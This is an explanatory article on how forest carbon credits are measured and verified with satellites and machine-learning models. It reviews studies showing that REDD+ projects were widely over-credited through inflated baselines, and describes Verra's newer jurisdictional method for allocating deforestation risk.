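# How carbon and biodiversity projects game AI-based verification

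## What an offset claim says and how satellites and AI check it

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to set against their own emissions, so credits are also called offsets. When a buyer uses a credit this way, the registry that issued it marks it as retired, and nobody can use it again. Projects can earn credits by handing out cleaner cookstoves or capturing landfill gas, for example, but a large share of credits come from land, including standing forest, replanted forest, wetlands and farm soil. Biodiversity credits, which have a newer and much smaller market, each represent a defined unit of gain for species or habitat.

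Before anyone can sell a credit, someone has to quantify what happened on the land. The trade calls this measurement, reporting and verification (MRV). In *Carbon Farming*, a survey of credits for farm soils, Priyanka, Charan and colleagues (2026) say that market cannot work without trusted MRV. Satellites, drones and machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from labelled examples and apply them to new data) now do much of this work, because a forest project can cover more ground than a field crew could walk in a year.

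The carbon credit market is modest in value. MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025* puts the credits retired in 2025 at 202 million tonnes, worth just over $1.4 billion. Stone's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* reports lower figures from the rating agency Sylvera, with 168 million credits retired, worth just over $1 billion. More credits were issued than retired, and MSCI counts 294 million tonnes issued in the year. The World Bank's total of 432 million, reported in the trade article *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions*, includes government-run schemes. About 70% of that total, or roughly 300 million, came from independent registries, which is close to MSCI's count. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) records a slight fall in credit prices across 2025, but by July Holder's *Carbon credit prices continue to rise, even as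 retirements fall* (2026) described rising prices. Buyers have committed far more money to credits that do not exist yet. Sylvera's *The State of Carbon Credits 2025* (2026) values the forward purchases announced in 2025 at about $12.25 billion.

### The arithmetic of a credit

Nine in ten of the credits retired in 2025, by MSCI's count, came from activities that reduce emissions, and the rest from activities that remove carbon from the air. A reduction is a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Projects and programmes that earn credits by reducing tropical deforestation and forest degradation, which go by the label REDD+, show the difficulty most clearly. Their credits follow from a short formula:

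credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage − buffer

Baseline emissions are the emissions assumed for the land without the project. Observed emissions are those that monitoring detects. Leakage is clearing that the project pushes elsewhere, as when a farmer who can no longer cut one forest cuts a nearby one. The buffer is a share of the credits that the developer (the party that runs the project and earns the money) may not sell. These credits go into a common pool, which the registry draws on when fire or logging later destroys forest that has already earned credits. Verra, the American non-profit that runs the largest registry, lets projects try insurance or a dedicated fund instead under the newest version of its standard.

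Take a forest of 10,000 hectares that stores 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. The baseline predicts a loss of 1% a year, which comes to 100 hectares and 40,000 tonnes. Monitoring finds a loss of 0.3%, or 30 hectares and 12,000 tonnes. On paper the project has saved 70 hectares and 28,000 tonnes. (Strictly, the 400 tonnes should be net of whatever carbon remains in the pasture or cropland that would replace the trees.)

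Developers must also estimate leakage, the clearing that a project displaces to other places. Verra's *VMD0055 Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024), which sets the accounting rules for clearing that no authority has permitted, requires them to monitor a belt of forest around the project. To account for people who might move further away, they survey at least 200 households in most cases and find the share that arrived within the last five years and uses land in ways that drive the clearing. They multiply the saved area by that share to get the area that counts as displaced. If one household in ten fits, they subtract 7 of the 70 hectares saved, or 2,800 tonnes at 400 tonnes per hectare. If the belt shows no extra clearing, wood markets play no part, and 20% of the remainder goes to the buffer, 20,160 tonnes are left.

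Now suppose that the counterfactual, meaning what would really have happened without the project, was a loss of 0.4% a year and not 1%.

| Tonnes of CO2 in one year | With the predicted loss of 1% | With the true counterfactual of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Observed emissions | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Difference | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| Leakage (10% of the difference) | 2,800 | 400 |
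| Buffer (20% of the remainder) | 5,040 | 720 |
| Credits for sale | 20,160 | 2,880 |

The predicted rate was 2.5 times the correct one, but the project received seven times as many credits as it should have. Credits depend on the difference between the predicted rate and the project's actual rate, so the credits are overstated by a factor of (1 − 0.3) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3) = 7. The smaller a project's real effect, the larger this factor becomes, and a project that changes nothing can still earn credits for the whole difference. The buffer doesn't correct this error because it covers later losses of real savings. In this example, six-sevenths of the credits, both in the buffer and on sale, represent no real savings.

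Over-crediting means issuing more credits than the real benefit justifies, whatever the cause, and it is common. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the rating agency Calyx Global, restates the agency's 2023 finding that most REDD projects claimed far more than independent baselines would support.

Developers have a financial incentive to inflate these figures. Each ten hectares in this example is worth 2,880 credits a year, or about $10,000 at the $3.5 a tonne that MSCI's global price index averaged in 2025. A developer can earn that sum by preventing ten more hectares of clearing, by raising the predicted clearing by ten hectares, or by using monitoring that misses ten cleared hectares. Entering a carbon density of 440 tonnes per hectare instead of 400 also raises the credits by a tenth, with no change in the forest. Only preventing clearing costs much, because it requires patrols, wages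 or payments to farmers, and buyers cannot tell which credits came from it.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

The developer designs the project, measures the carbon, monitors the clearing and writes the reports. An auditor, officially called a validation/verification body (VVB), checks those reports against the registry's rules. The registry sets the rules, records the project and issues the credits. Rating agencies publish their own non-binding grades of projects. Most buyers are companies with climate targets, but airlines also buy credits to comply with an international scheme for their sector.

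Buyers pay the developer for credits, sometimes through a broker. The developer usually pays the auditor, and also pays the registry a fee on the credits it issues. Rating agencies sell their grades largely to buyers and investors. An auditor who rejects a figure is therefore rejecting a client's figure, and a registry that issues fewer credits earns less in fees. The people who produce and check the figures mostly benefit when they are high, though this does not make any particular audit a bad one.

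Buyers are a weaker check on carbon credits than on most goods, because they can't weigh a credit as they could a delivery of cement. They get a database entry, which supports a climate claim equally well whether or not the tonne is real, at least until someone shows that it isn't. Buyers do pay more for highly rated credits; MSCI's index for those rated BBB or above averaged $6.8 a tonne in 2025, about $5.1 more than its index for lower grades. That premium rewards good projects, but it also gives developers a reason to focus on whatever the raters measure.

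Verra's *VM0048 Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), the parent document of the accounting rules above, transfers part of the work from developers to firms under contract to the registry. These firms estimate past deforestation and map future risk for a whole country or state. The developer still chooses the carbon values per hectare, runs the household survey and monitors clearing during the project. Every monitoring report must give the area cleared in the project and in the belt, with the resulting emissions and a 90% confidence interval for sampling error. Much of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own measurements.

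### Four jobs for the models

Remote sensing means collecting information about the ground from a distance, by satellite, aircraft or drone. *Remote Sensing* (Ament, Fesenmyer and Yeo, 2025), The Nature Conservancy's guide for credit buyers, separates direct measures from derived products. Direct measures, such as canopy height and greenness, need cleaning and calibration but generally no model. Derived products, such as maps of land cover or carbon, have to be inferred by a model, usually one trained on field observations. The distinction matters because sellers tend to present both as satellite data. Ament and colleagues also warn that some firms' methods are too opaque for a buyer to know how they use the imagery.

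Models do four jobs in checking a forest project. One is land-cover classification, in which a model assigns each pixel (one cell of the image, often 30 metres across) to a class such as forest or pasture. Its accuracy depends on both how often the pixels it labels as forest are forest on the ground and how often it labels real forest as forest. The result determines whether land can enter a project, since Verra admits only land that has been forest for at least ten years. Countries define forest by different minimum levels of canopy cover, from 10% to 30%, and near the threshold a small error in reading the image can change the class.

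Change detection compares images from different dates to find where forest has been lost. People still do much of this work. According to Verra's *REDD Has Never Been Easy*, trained interpreters label thousands of sample plots by eye on high-resolution images for the official estimate of past deforestation, which often takes several months. Selective logging and fuelwood collection are harder to detect than clearing because they remove carbon from land that is still mapped as forest.

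Satellites cannot measure biomass directly, so estimates combine satellite imagery with field measurements. Field crews measure trunks and heights in sample plots, and standard equations convert those measurements into biomass. A model trained to relate the plot values to canopy height or greenness in the imagery then estimates biomass in the rest of the forest. The error in these estimates generally grows with the model's complexity.

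Risk prediction uses a model that learns where clearing has tended to happen (near roads, rivers, towns and earlier clearings) and gives every pixel an expected future loss. Verra adds up the expected losses inside a project to get its baseline area. The model only distributes the total loss expected across the whole country or state. Verra sets that total by assuming that the average deforestation of the past ten years will continue for the next six.

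| Job | Terms it can observe | Terms it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying land cover | None alone; it fixes where forest stands on a given date | What the land would have become |
| Detecting change | The cleared area behind observed emissions; clearing in the belt, which is part of leakage | Clearing that the project prevented; whether the project caused clearing elsewhere |
| Estimating biomass | None directly; it supplies modelled tonnes per hectare for baseline and observed emissions | Carbon that leaves little trace in the canopy, such as roots and soil |
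| Predicting risk | None; it forecasts the baseline and can inform the buffer | The counterfactual; losses still to come |

Better sensors will reduce most of these errors. A crew with tape measures can find out if a biomass model is off by 20%, and a sharper image will show a clearing that a map missed. But no instrument can measure the baseline, because it describes what would have happened to the forest without the project. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the project with similar land elsewhere, which is often good evidence but is still an inference from other places.

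### Error, exploitation and fraud

Each figure in the formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for raising it. Gaming means raising the proxy without the matching real benefit, and it can be lawful or criminal. An inflated number does not prove gaming, because the 1% prediction in the example could have come from an honest mistake, a convenient choice within the rules or a lie. The credits overstate the benefit to the atmosphere by 17,280 tonnes in all three cases, but proving each one would take different evidence.

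The simplest explanation for a wrong measurement is honest error. Clouds hide the ground, and a deciduous forest photographed when leafless can look like farmland. Verra requires its benchmark maps to reach 90% accuracy for forest but only 70% for deforestation, and these thresholds fall to 80% and 60% where sparse forest predominates. A map can therefore pass with many clearings wrong and nobody at fault. To support a finding of honest error, an investigator would repeat the measurement independently and check whether the errors across many projects fall on both sides of the truth, as unmotivated mistakes should. This test can mislead if the owners who sign up are those who happen to benefit from the map's errors, because the errors among enrolled projects will then lean towards over-crediting even though every one was innocent.

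Developers can lawfully exploit the choices that the rules leave them. Verra concedes that its older methods gave developers discretion over the reference area, the outside land whose past deforestation was the basis for the prediction, though it maintains that the approach was credible for its time. More recently, some developers have had a choice about timing. Existing projects must adopt the new risk maps at their next verification, unless they request that verification within six months of the maps' release. Calyx Global found that two of the five Peruvian projects seeking verification would avoid the maps in this round, and that all four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia probably would too. Its preliminary analysis of 15 established Brazilian projects suggests that the maps would cut their credits by about 40% on average. All of these filings were within the rules,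 but it is less clear whether they were gaming, because a developer short of cash also has reason to file early.

Proving exploitation requires knowing which options the rules allowed and how much each would have paid, then showing that developers repeatedly chose the profitable one. Carbon values can be tested this way. Calyx Global plans to compare the values that different developers select within the same ecosystem, where a consistent preference for high values would be hard to attribute to differences in the trees.

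Fraud requires a false statement and a person who knew it was false. Imagery can help show that a statement is false, for instance by showing bare ground where a report describes forest, but it can't show what anyone knew. For that, an investigator needs records such as original field sheets, instructions to staff, payment records, or two versions of the same spreadsheet. Verra requires developers to record field measurements in enough detail for someone else to repeat the sampling, to re-measure some plots as a check, and to keep the data sheets for the life of the project. If an auditor goes back to a plot and finds thinner trunks than the sheets describe, the cause could still be a careless crew or a badly placed tape. A message telling the crew what to write would show that the false entries were deliberate.

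## How much over-crediting has been found and where it enters

To find out how many of a forest project's credits are real, researchers re-estimate its baseline by measuring how much forest people cleared over the same years on similar land that had no project. This baseline is ex post (estimated after the event), while the developers' baselines were ex ante (forecast before the crediting period began). The difference matters most when conditions change. If falling beef prices slow clearing across a whole region, clearing slows on the comparison land too, and the project receives no credits for the slowdown. Under a forecast made five years earlier, the project would receive credits for the whole slowdown.

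### Building a comparison

Matching compares many small pieces of land. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, used a version named PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne), which pairs single pixels of 30 by 30 metres. The procedure runs like this:

1. Sample points across the project and record the elevation, slope, travel time to healthcare (a stand-in for access to markets) and surrounding forest cover of each. Record the cover at the project's start and also five and ten years earlier.
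2. Collect candidate points in the same country and type of ecosystem, at least 5 km from any REDD+ project and at most 2,000 km from the one under study.
3. Take a random tenth of the project's points. Pair each with the candidate that has the same land-cover history and comes closest on everything else.
4. Throw out the whole set of pairs if the two groups still differ by more than a quarter of a standard deviation on any characteristic.
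5. Measure how much forest each group has lost since the project began, and subtract. Repeat with 100 random samples and average the results.

A synthetic control treats the project as one block. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, assembled a pool of areas without projects, called donors, and searched for the weighted blend that best matched the project's deforestation before it started. Suppose the best blend is 60% of one donor and 40% of another. If those donors lose 50 and 100 hectares once the project is running, the synthetic control loses 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 hectares. If the project lost 40, the estimated saving is 30 hectares. To test the blend, researchers fit it on the earlier pre-project years and compare it with the project in the later pre-project years. They also run placebo tests, applying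 the same procedure to places that never had a project. If those places also show large "savings", a large saving in a real project is weak evidence that the project reduced deforestation.

Either way, the researchers must have data on every important confounder, meaning a factor that affects both where projects go and how much forest is lost. If developers chose a forest because a road was about to reach it, and the data don't include the road, the comparison land will lose less forest than the project land would have lost without the project, and the project will look less effective than it was. Swinfield and colleagues cite tests on simulated landscapes, where the true deforestation rate is known, as evidence that the methods are reliable. Those tests are reassuring about the statistics, but they can't rule out missing confounders in real data, because a simulated landscape contains only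 the drivers its builders thought of.

### The estimates

Much of the public argument about over-crediting began with a study by West and colleagues, who examined projects in six countries. After they discarded sites with poor comparisons, 26 remained, and six of those showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data on their baselines, the researchers estimated that 5.5 million of 89 million credits, or 6.2%, represented real reductions.

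However, the 89 million was the developers' projection up to 2020, and these projects had received only 62 million credits by November 2021. Measured against credits issued, the share is about 9%. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticised the published version of the study for using projected credits and found a second mistake in its conversion of hectares to tonnes. Correcting both raised the real share from 6.1% to 9.8%. They also reject the study's underlying method, but with these two corrections alone, about nine in ten credits would still be unsupported.

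In October 2025 Tang, Yang and colleagues published a larger study in *Science*. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of them works, they built synthetic controls for 52 Verra projects, divided into 66 units. Of these, 21 (32%) lost significantly less forest than their controls and 11 (17%) lost more. The developers of 18 projects reported baselines far above what the data supported. For most projects in Colombia, developers claimed more than ten times the deforestation risk that the researchers estimated.

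For the 48 projects with public credit data, iDiv reports that up to 228 million credits were issued by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million were likely to be real. It also puts the real share at 13.2% of "tradable credits", but 35 million is 15.4% of 228 million. A share of 13.2% would require either a total of about 265 million credits or a real number nearer 30 million, and iDiv gives no separate total for tradable credits. The safest way to quote the result is "roughly 13 to 15%". Buyers had already used 127 million of the credits, so even if those included every real one, about 92 million tonnes of the claimed offsets were not real.

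Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* describes 13.2% as nearly twice the 6 to 7% found in earlier studies, and attributes the increase to a broader, more recent sample and more robust methods. Some of the increase may come from a different denominator, since West and colleagues divided by projected credits.

Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations, including those by the teams of West and Tang, covering 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. When the available estimates were averaged, 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. This ratio was 4.1 for the average project and about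 4.0 after leaving out the nine biggest issuers.

Four invented projects show how one set of data can produce such different ratios.

| Project | Claimed saving (hectares) | Estimated saving (hectares) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| C | 900 | 150 | 6 |
| D | 400 | −50 | Undefined |
| Total | 1,600 | 200 | 8 |

The three usable ratios average 4, but the total claimed is eight times the total saved. Project C counts for more in the totals because it is large. Project D is excluded from the average because a negative ratio would be meaningless, but it adds 400 hectares to the total claimed and subtracts 50 from the total saved. Without D, the ratio of the totals would be 4.8. Swinfield and colleagues likewise excluded the eight projects with negative estimates from the 4.1 figure but included them in the 10.7 figure, and they attribute most of the overall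 excess to a few very large issuers.

The relevant figure is therefore 4.1 for choosing a project at random and 10.7 for judging the market as a whole. Both are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.7 to 7.0 and 5.4 to 26.5, respectively. Both compare hectares, so they leave out any error in the carbon that a developer assigned to each hectare.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. They matched circular plots of about 7 hectares and compared nine statistical models across 36 projects. For the 23 projects with usable claims, the developers reported about 123,099 hectares of avoided deforestation and the researchers estimated 31,822, a ratio of 3.9. Two projects made up about half of the claimed area, and five claimed less than they saved. The sample excluded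 projects with too little undisturbed moist forest or too few good matches, and 33 of the 36 were in the Americas. The 3.9 and 10.7 figures describe different groups of projects, so they do not really contradict each other.

| Evaluation | Projects | What the developers claimed | Share that the estimates support |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 89 million projected credits | 6% |
| The same estimate against credits issued | 18 | 62 million credits | 9% |
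| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 228 million credits | 13–15% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | Hectares of avoided deforestation | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 123,099 hectares | 26% |

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because their work overlaps. West and Guizar-Coutiño are both co-authors of the Swinfield synthesis, which uses their earlier estimates, and three of its six evaluations rely on the same satellite map. Tang's separate team, based mainly in China, also found that most credits lacked support. Over-crediting can be smaller outside the tropics. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* puts it at about 29% of the credits analysed.

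### From 0.18% to 0.95%

An inflated saving must come from either the baseline or the figure for clearing in the project itself. Swinfield and colleagues had the data to separate the two for 17 projects. They started with their own estimate, replaced its inputs with the developers' one at a time, and recorded the median saving after each change.

| Change to the calculation | Median saving (% of forest a year) | Share of the excess |
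|---|---|---|
| None: matched controls and one satellite map throughout | 0.18 | – |
| Use the developer's figure for clearing in the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Use the developer's reference area in place of the matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Allow for the developers' own maps, which show less clearing | 0.35 | −38% |
| Use the developer's final forecast | 0.95 | +78% |

The total excess is 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77 percentage points a year. The move from 0.20 to 0.64 adds 0.44 points, or 57% of the excess. The other shares are calculated the same way, and all the shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

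The large jump at the reference area occurred because developers predicted the future of remote forest from the history of forest that was easier to reach. The reference area for Peru's project 958 was just outside the project boundary, but the average journey to healthcare took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from inside the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. Across the 17 projects, reference areas were significantly more accessible and less forested than the project areas they represented.

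The negative step reflects developers' use of bespoke forest maps, trained for each site, which tended to show less clearing than the European Union map that the researchers used. A developer who measured the reference area with a bespoke map would have recorded less past clearing there, which should have lowered the baseline. Project documents rarely report the bespoke-map rate for the reference area, so Swinfield and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the EU map's rate by 0.58, the median ratio between the two kinds of map inside the projects. The last step, from 0.35 to 0.95, is the remainder, which they attribute to the forecasting models that predicted future clearing from past clearing.

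The researchers warn that this last assignment is considerably uncertain. With only 17 projects, most of the individual steps were not statistically significant, although the full gap between 0.18 and 0.95 was. The 57% also combines differences between places with changes over time. According to the paper's methods, the researchers measured reference areas over the historical period and matched controls over the life of the project, so a general decline in clearing would look like a badly chosen reference area.

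The doubtful 0.58 barely affects the baseline's total share of the excess, which is about 97% with the correction (57 − 38 + 78) or without it (57 + 40). How to divide that share between the choice of land and the forecast remains unsettled. Without the correction, the forecasting step runs from 0.64 to 0.95 and accounts for 40% of the excess instead of 78%. If a registry had replaced every developer's figure for clearing inside these 17 projects with the EU map's figure, it would have removed about 2% of the excess.

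### Global maps against bespoke maps

Developers and their allies answer that the evaluations are wrong, and one of their objections is to the satellite data. West and colleagues used Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of tree loss. Mitchard and colleagues point out that the map's creators warn against estimating areas by counting its pixels. Mitchard and several co-authors work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and another co-author sits on an advisory group at Verra, but their argument is simple enough to check.

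Take two areas of equal size A, with true clearing D₁ and D₂. Suppose the map catches a fraction R_d of real clearing and wrongly marks a fraction R_f of intact forest as cleared. The map will then show R_d × D + R_f × (A − D) in each area. Subtract one area from the other and the terms in A cancel, leaving

mapped difference = (D₁ − D₂) × (R_d − R_f)

The map shrinks every difference between a project and its control to R_d − R_f times its true size. Mitchard and colleagues use R_d = 0.19 and R_f = 0.08 for the drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, taken from a study based on field plots and radar. The difference between these rates is 0.11, so a project that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped 11% of it. The map's creators report rates of 0.83 and 0.002 for the wet tropics, where the map would understate a project's effect by only 17%.

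The estimate of over-crediting depends heavily on which error applies. If the wet-tropics error affected all six evaluations in the Swinfield synthesis, the over-crediting ratio would drop from 10.7 to about 8.9. With the African error, it would drop to about 1.2, which would mean little over-crediting.

*Response to West et al. (2023)*, by the forest carbon project developer Permian Global, adds that a fair comparison needs identical methods on both sides. Swinfield and colleagues could compare global maps with developers' bespoke maps only inside the projects, where developers had published their own measurements. If global maps missed most clearing, they should show less of it than the bespoke maps. In 36 projects, the EU map showed more, with a median of 0.26% a year against the developers' 0.17%. The researchers suggest that a map built from images taken on many dates detects clearings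 that regrow before the second of a developer's two images.

This is good evidence, but the test has limits. The EU map counted short-lived damage to undisturbed forest as loss. When the researchers counted only lasting clearance and included forest that was already degraded at the start, the map's loss rates fell and no longer differed significantly from the developers'. Agreement with developers is also a weak standard of accuracy, since developers gain from reporting little clearing. The EU map covers only moist forest, whereas the most damaging error rates come from dry woodland. The objection is not enough to defend the credits in moist forests, which make up most of the evidence, but it may still be valid for projects in dry African woodland.

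### Threats that the comparisons leave out

Verra raised a different objection in its 2023 review of the early studies. It argued that deforestation depends on local farming practices, technology, markets and other economic activity, and that the synthetic controls by West and colleagues captured almost none of this. Verra also said that developers choose forests that face a serious threat, while the comparison areas probably faced little.

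Mitchard and colleagues found that a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, set up to keep a logging concession in dense rainforest from becoming active, had been matched with four donor areas, of which three were savanna woodland and none was in a concession. They also objected that a match could be accepted with a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area, when some projects had lost less forest than that in total before they began. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed. Dropping one filter from the procedure reversed the result for seven sites, including a Colombian project that went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

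These criticisms seriously weaken West and colleagues' results for individual projects, but they affect later work less. PACT takes its controls from the same type of ecosystem as the project, so it doesn't compare rainforest with savanna, though its data still don't cover logging concessions. A worldwide study will always leave out some local threat, so it is more useful to ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the results.

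Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues borrowed their approach from the 1950s dispute over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that genes that predispose people to both smoking and lung cancer might explain why smokers got the disease more often. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied that smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain it.

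For forests, the researchers first measured how well each known factor predicted both where projects were located and how much forest was lost, after adjusting for the other factors. Travel time to the nearest town was consistently the strongest predictor. They then recalculated the savings of the 23 projects, assuming a hidden factor one, two or three times as strong as travel time.

| Strength of the hidden factor | Projects whose estimated saving reaches the claim | Projects still over-credited |
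|---|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 | 18 |
| Equal to travel time | 10 | 13 |
| Twice travel time | 15 | 8 |
| Three times travel time | 17 | 6 |

The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than this table supports. A hidden factor twice as powerful as travel time would explain the over-crediting in ten of the 18 over-credited projects. But it would have to operate unobserved in project after project, and the researchers know of no variable that strong in the literature on REDD+. They also ran the test on a model that gave larger savings than the alternatives, which made the over-crediting easier to explain. The calculation could be misleading if hidden and visible factors interact or have non-linear effects. An unseen local threat could therefore plausibly explain the over-crediting in particular projects, but it is a poor explanation for the total.

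Verra's review weakens the objection. It called a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño's team "mostly reliable" and stressed its finding that projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. The 2026 paper reanalyses the projects from that study and gets almost the same average effect, but finds over-crediting when it compares its estimates with the developers' claims. The two results are compatible because a project can reduce deforestation and still be over-credited. If a project halves clearing from 0.4% to 0.2% a year but its baseline predicted 1%, it claims a reduction of 0.8 percentage points when the real reduction was 0.2.

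### Mistake or gaming

A ratio of four or eleven can arise without cheating. West's study offered three explanations for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extended alarming trends in good faith, baselines fixed for ten years may have gone out of date, and some developers may have exaggerated to earn more. West told Eos, an Earth science magazine, that developers have an incentive to exaggerate their baselines. But politics can also upset a forecast. Down To Earth's report on the Tang study gives the example of the surge in clearing in the Brazilian Amazon under President Jair Bolsonaro between 2019 and 2021. A baseline drawn up before or during that surge could be wrong even if the developer was honest.

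Of the 23 projects in the sample, 18 claimed too much and five too little, but honest errors can also lean one way when they share a cause. Conservation projects of all kinds tend to be on remote land, where the threat is low, and a method that predicts the future of that land from busier places will exaggerate the threat for everyone who uses it.

Swinfield and colleagues come closest to evidence of exploitation. They found that for most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible baseline than the developer's. They conclude that this flexibility contributed to over-crediting, and note that both developers and certifiers had money at stake. But one of the researchers, Julia Jones, says in the University of Cambridge's announcement that bad credits do not necessarily mean bad projects. A developer could have picked a method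 that yielded more credits because it paid more, because a consultant already knew how to use it, or because it seemed to suit the site. The researchers took developers' claims from documents on Verra's public registry, which show the baseline each developer submitted, but not its reasons for choosing it or any alternatives it calculated and discarded.

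## Setting the baseline so that the developer cannot choose it

Verra's rules gave developers a wide choice of baselines. The first REDD+ projects could use any of four methods (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). In each, the developer projected the past clearing of a reference area onto the project's own forest.

### What the older methods left open

Swinfield and colleagues compare the four methods across the 44 projects in their synthesis. The "drivers" in the table are conditions that make clearing more likely, such as easy access.

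| Method | Projects | How closely the reference area had to match the project | Permitted ways of predicting future clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | 11 | Drivers within 10% of the project's range | Historical average, or a regression for proportions |
| VM0007 | 15 | Drivers within 20% of the project's range | Historical average, straight or curved trend, or population growth |
| VM0009 | 3 | No defined requirement | An S-shaped (logistic) curve |
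| VM0015 | 15 | Drivers within 10% of the project's range | Historical average, straight or curved trend, or simulation |

A tolerance on the range still allows large differences in accessibility. Two forests can both span one to forty hours' travel from the nearest town, yet most of one may lie near the town and most of the other far from it. In practice, even the ranges often failed to match. In 82% of the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, the reference area contained places easier to reach than anywhere inside the project.

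At Peru's project 958, the reference area differed from the project by 1.02 standard deviations in travel time and 0.58 in forest cover, both well above the 0.25 at which the researchers rejected their own matches. Land just outside the boundary can also be a poor comparison, because a project in deep forest usually has more accessible forest on at least one side. The closest matches for project 958 were scattered across Peru.

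Calyx Global, in *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* (2024), called such reference areas gerrymandered, after the practice of drawing voting districts to get a chosen result. Developers could also choose among approved methods, and Swinfield and colleagues cite West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, as evidence that projects selected those that gave higher estimates of avoided clearing. The choice mattered, because the results of one method, VM0006, did not differ significantly from the independent estimates on the four projects where Swinfield's team examined it.

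The invented forest from earlier shows how the choices add up. It covers 10,000 hectares and loses 0.3% a year with the project, but would have lost 0.4% without it. The developer has two candidate reference areas. In the remote one, people have cleared a steady 0.4% a year. In the other, near a road, the annual rate has risen in equal steps from 0.32% to 0.68% over ten years.

| Baseline | Predicted loss per year | Hectares "saved" per year | Tonnes of CO2 claimed, before deductions |
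|---|---|---|---|
| Remote area, ten-year average | 0.40% | 10 | 4,000 |
| Roadside area, ten-year average | 0.50% | 20 | 8,000 |
| Roadside area, average of the last five years | 0.60% | 30 | 12,000 |
| Roadside area, straight trend over the next ten years | 0.90% | 60 | 24,000 |

By choosing the area, the length of the history and the model, the developer raises the claim sixfold without falsifying anything. Each choice is also defensible. Recent years are arguably a better guide than old ones, and a trend that has lasted ten years may well continue. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed the method would have to pass any of the resulting baselines.

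### How VM0048 builds a baseline

Verra's replacement, VM0048, takes those three choices away from the developer. Its module for unplanned deforestation, VMD0055, starts with the total clearing in a country or state and assigns each project a share. Calyx Global compares this to dividing a pie, because a larger share for one project leaves less for other land. The baselines across a jurisdiction therefore cannot add up to more than its total.

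The first step is to estimate the total. Interpreters classify sample plots using images with a resolution of 10 metres or finer at the start and end of a ten-year reference period. The contractor can sample high-risk land more densely, and then weights each group of plots by its share of the territory. Imagine a state of 10 million hectares in which high-risk land covers 20% and low-risk land 80%, with 1,000 plots in each. If people cleared 100 of the high-risk plots and 10 of the low-risk ones, the estimated share cleared is

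0.2 × 100/1,000 + 0.8 × 10/1,000 = 2.8%

which is 280,000 hectares in ten years. Verra accepts this estimate in full if the margin of error (half the width of the 90% confidence interval) is at most 10% of the estimate, and refuses it above 20%. Between those limits it applies a discount equal to the margin × 0.4307 ÷ 1.6449. The margin here is about 18.5%, so the discount is 4.9%, and about 266,400 hectares remain, or 26,640 a year. The discount can never exceed 5.2%, which makes it a modest penalty for a rather uncertain number.

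This total excludes plantations, tidal zones and large areas of authorised clearing. It also excludes large clearings caused by infrastructure or natural disasters when the contractor can separate them from other losses.

Next the contractor maps forest at the start, middle and end of the reference period. The contractor uses the map to locate clearing and the sample plots to measure how much there was, which avoids the errors of counting pixels on a map.

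The third product is the risk map. Under Verra's *VT0007 Unplanned Deforestation Allocation (UDef-A)* (2024), the contractor first builds a benchmark from a single variable, the distance to the forest edge:

1. Find the distance within which 99.5% of past clearing took place. In the tool's example this is 2,175 metres.
2. Divide the forest inside that distance into 29 bands, narrow at the edge and wider further in, and put all deeper forest into a thirtieth. The band nearest the edge in the example is under 5 metres wide, and the widest of the 29 is about 300 metres.
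3. Within each administrative district, calculate the share of each band that people cleared.
4. Update the forest edge and apply those shares to the forest that remains.

If people cleared 2% of the forest 113 to 131 metres from the edge in one district, the benchmark predicts a 2% loss for forest now at that distance in the same district, before any adjustment to the total.

The contractor must then build at least two alternative maps, which can add roads, towns, population and other factors. It fits the model behind each map to the first half of the reference period, predicts clearing in the second half and compares the prediction with the actual clearing. The best map is used. This is a good test of where clearing happens, but it does not validate the total, which comes from the ten-year average whichever map is chosen.

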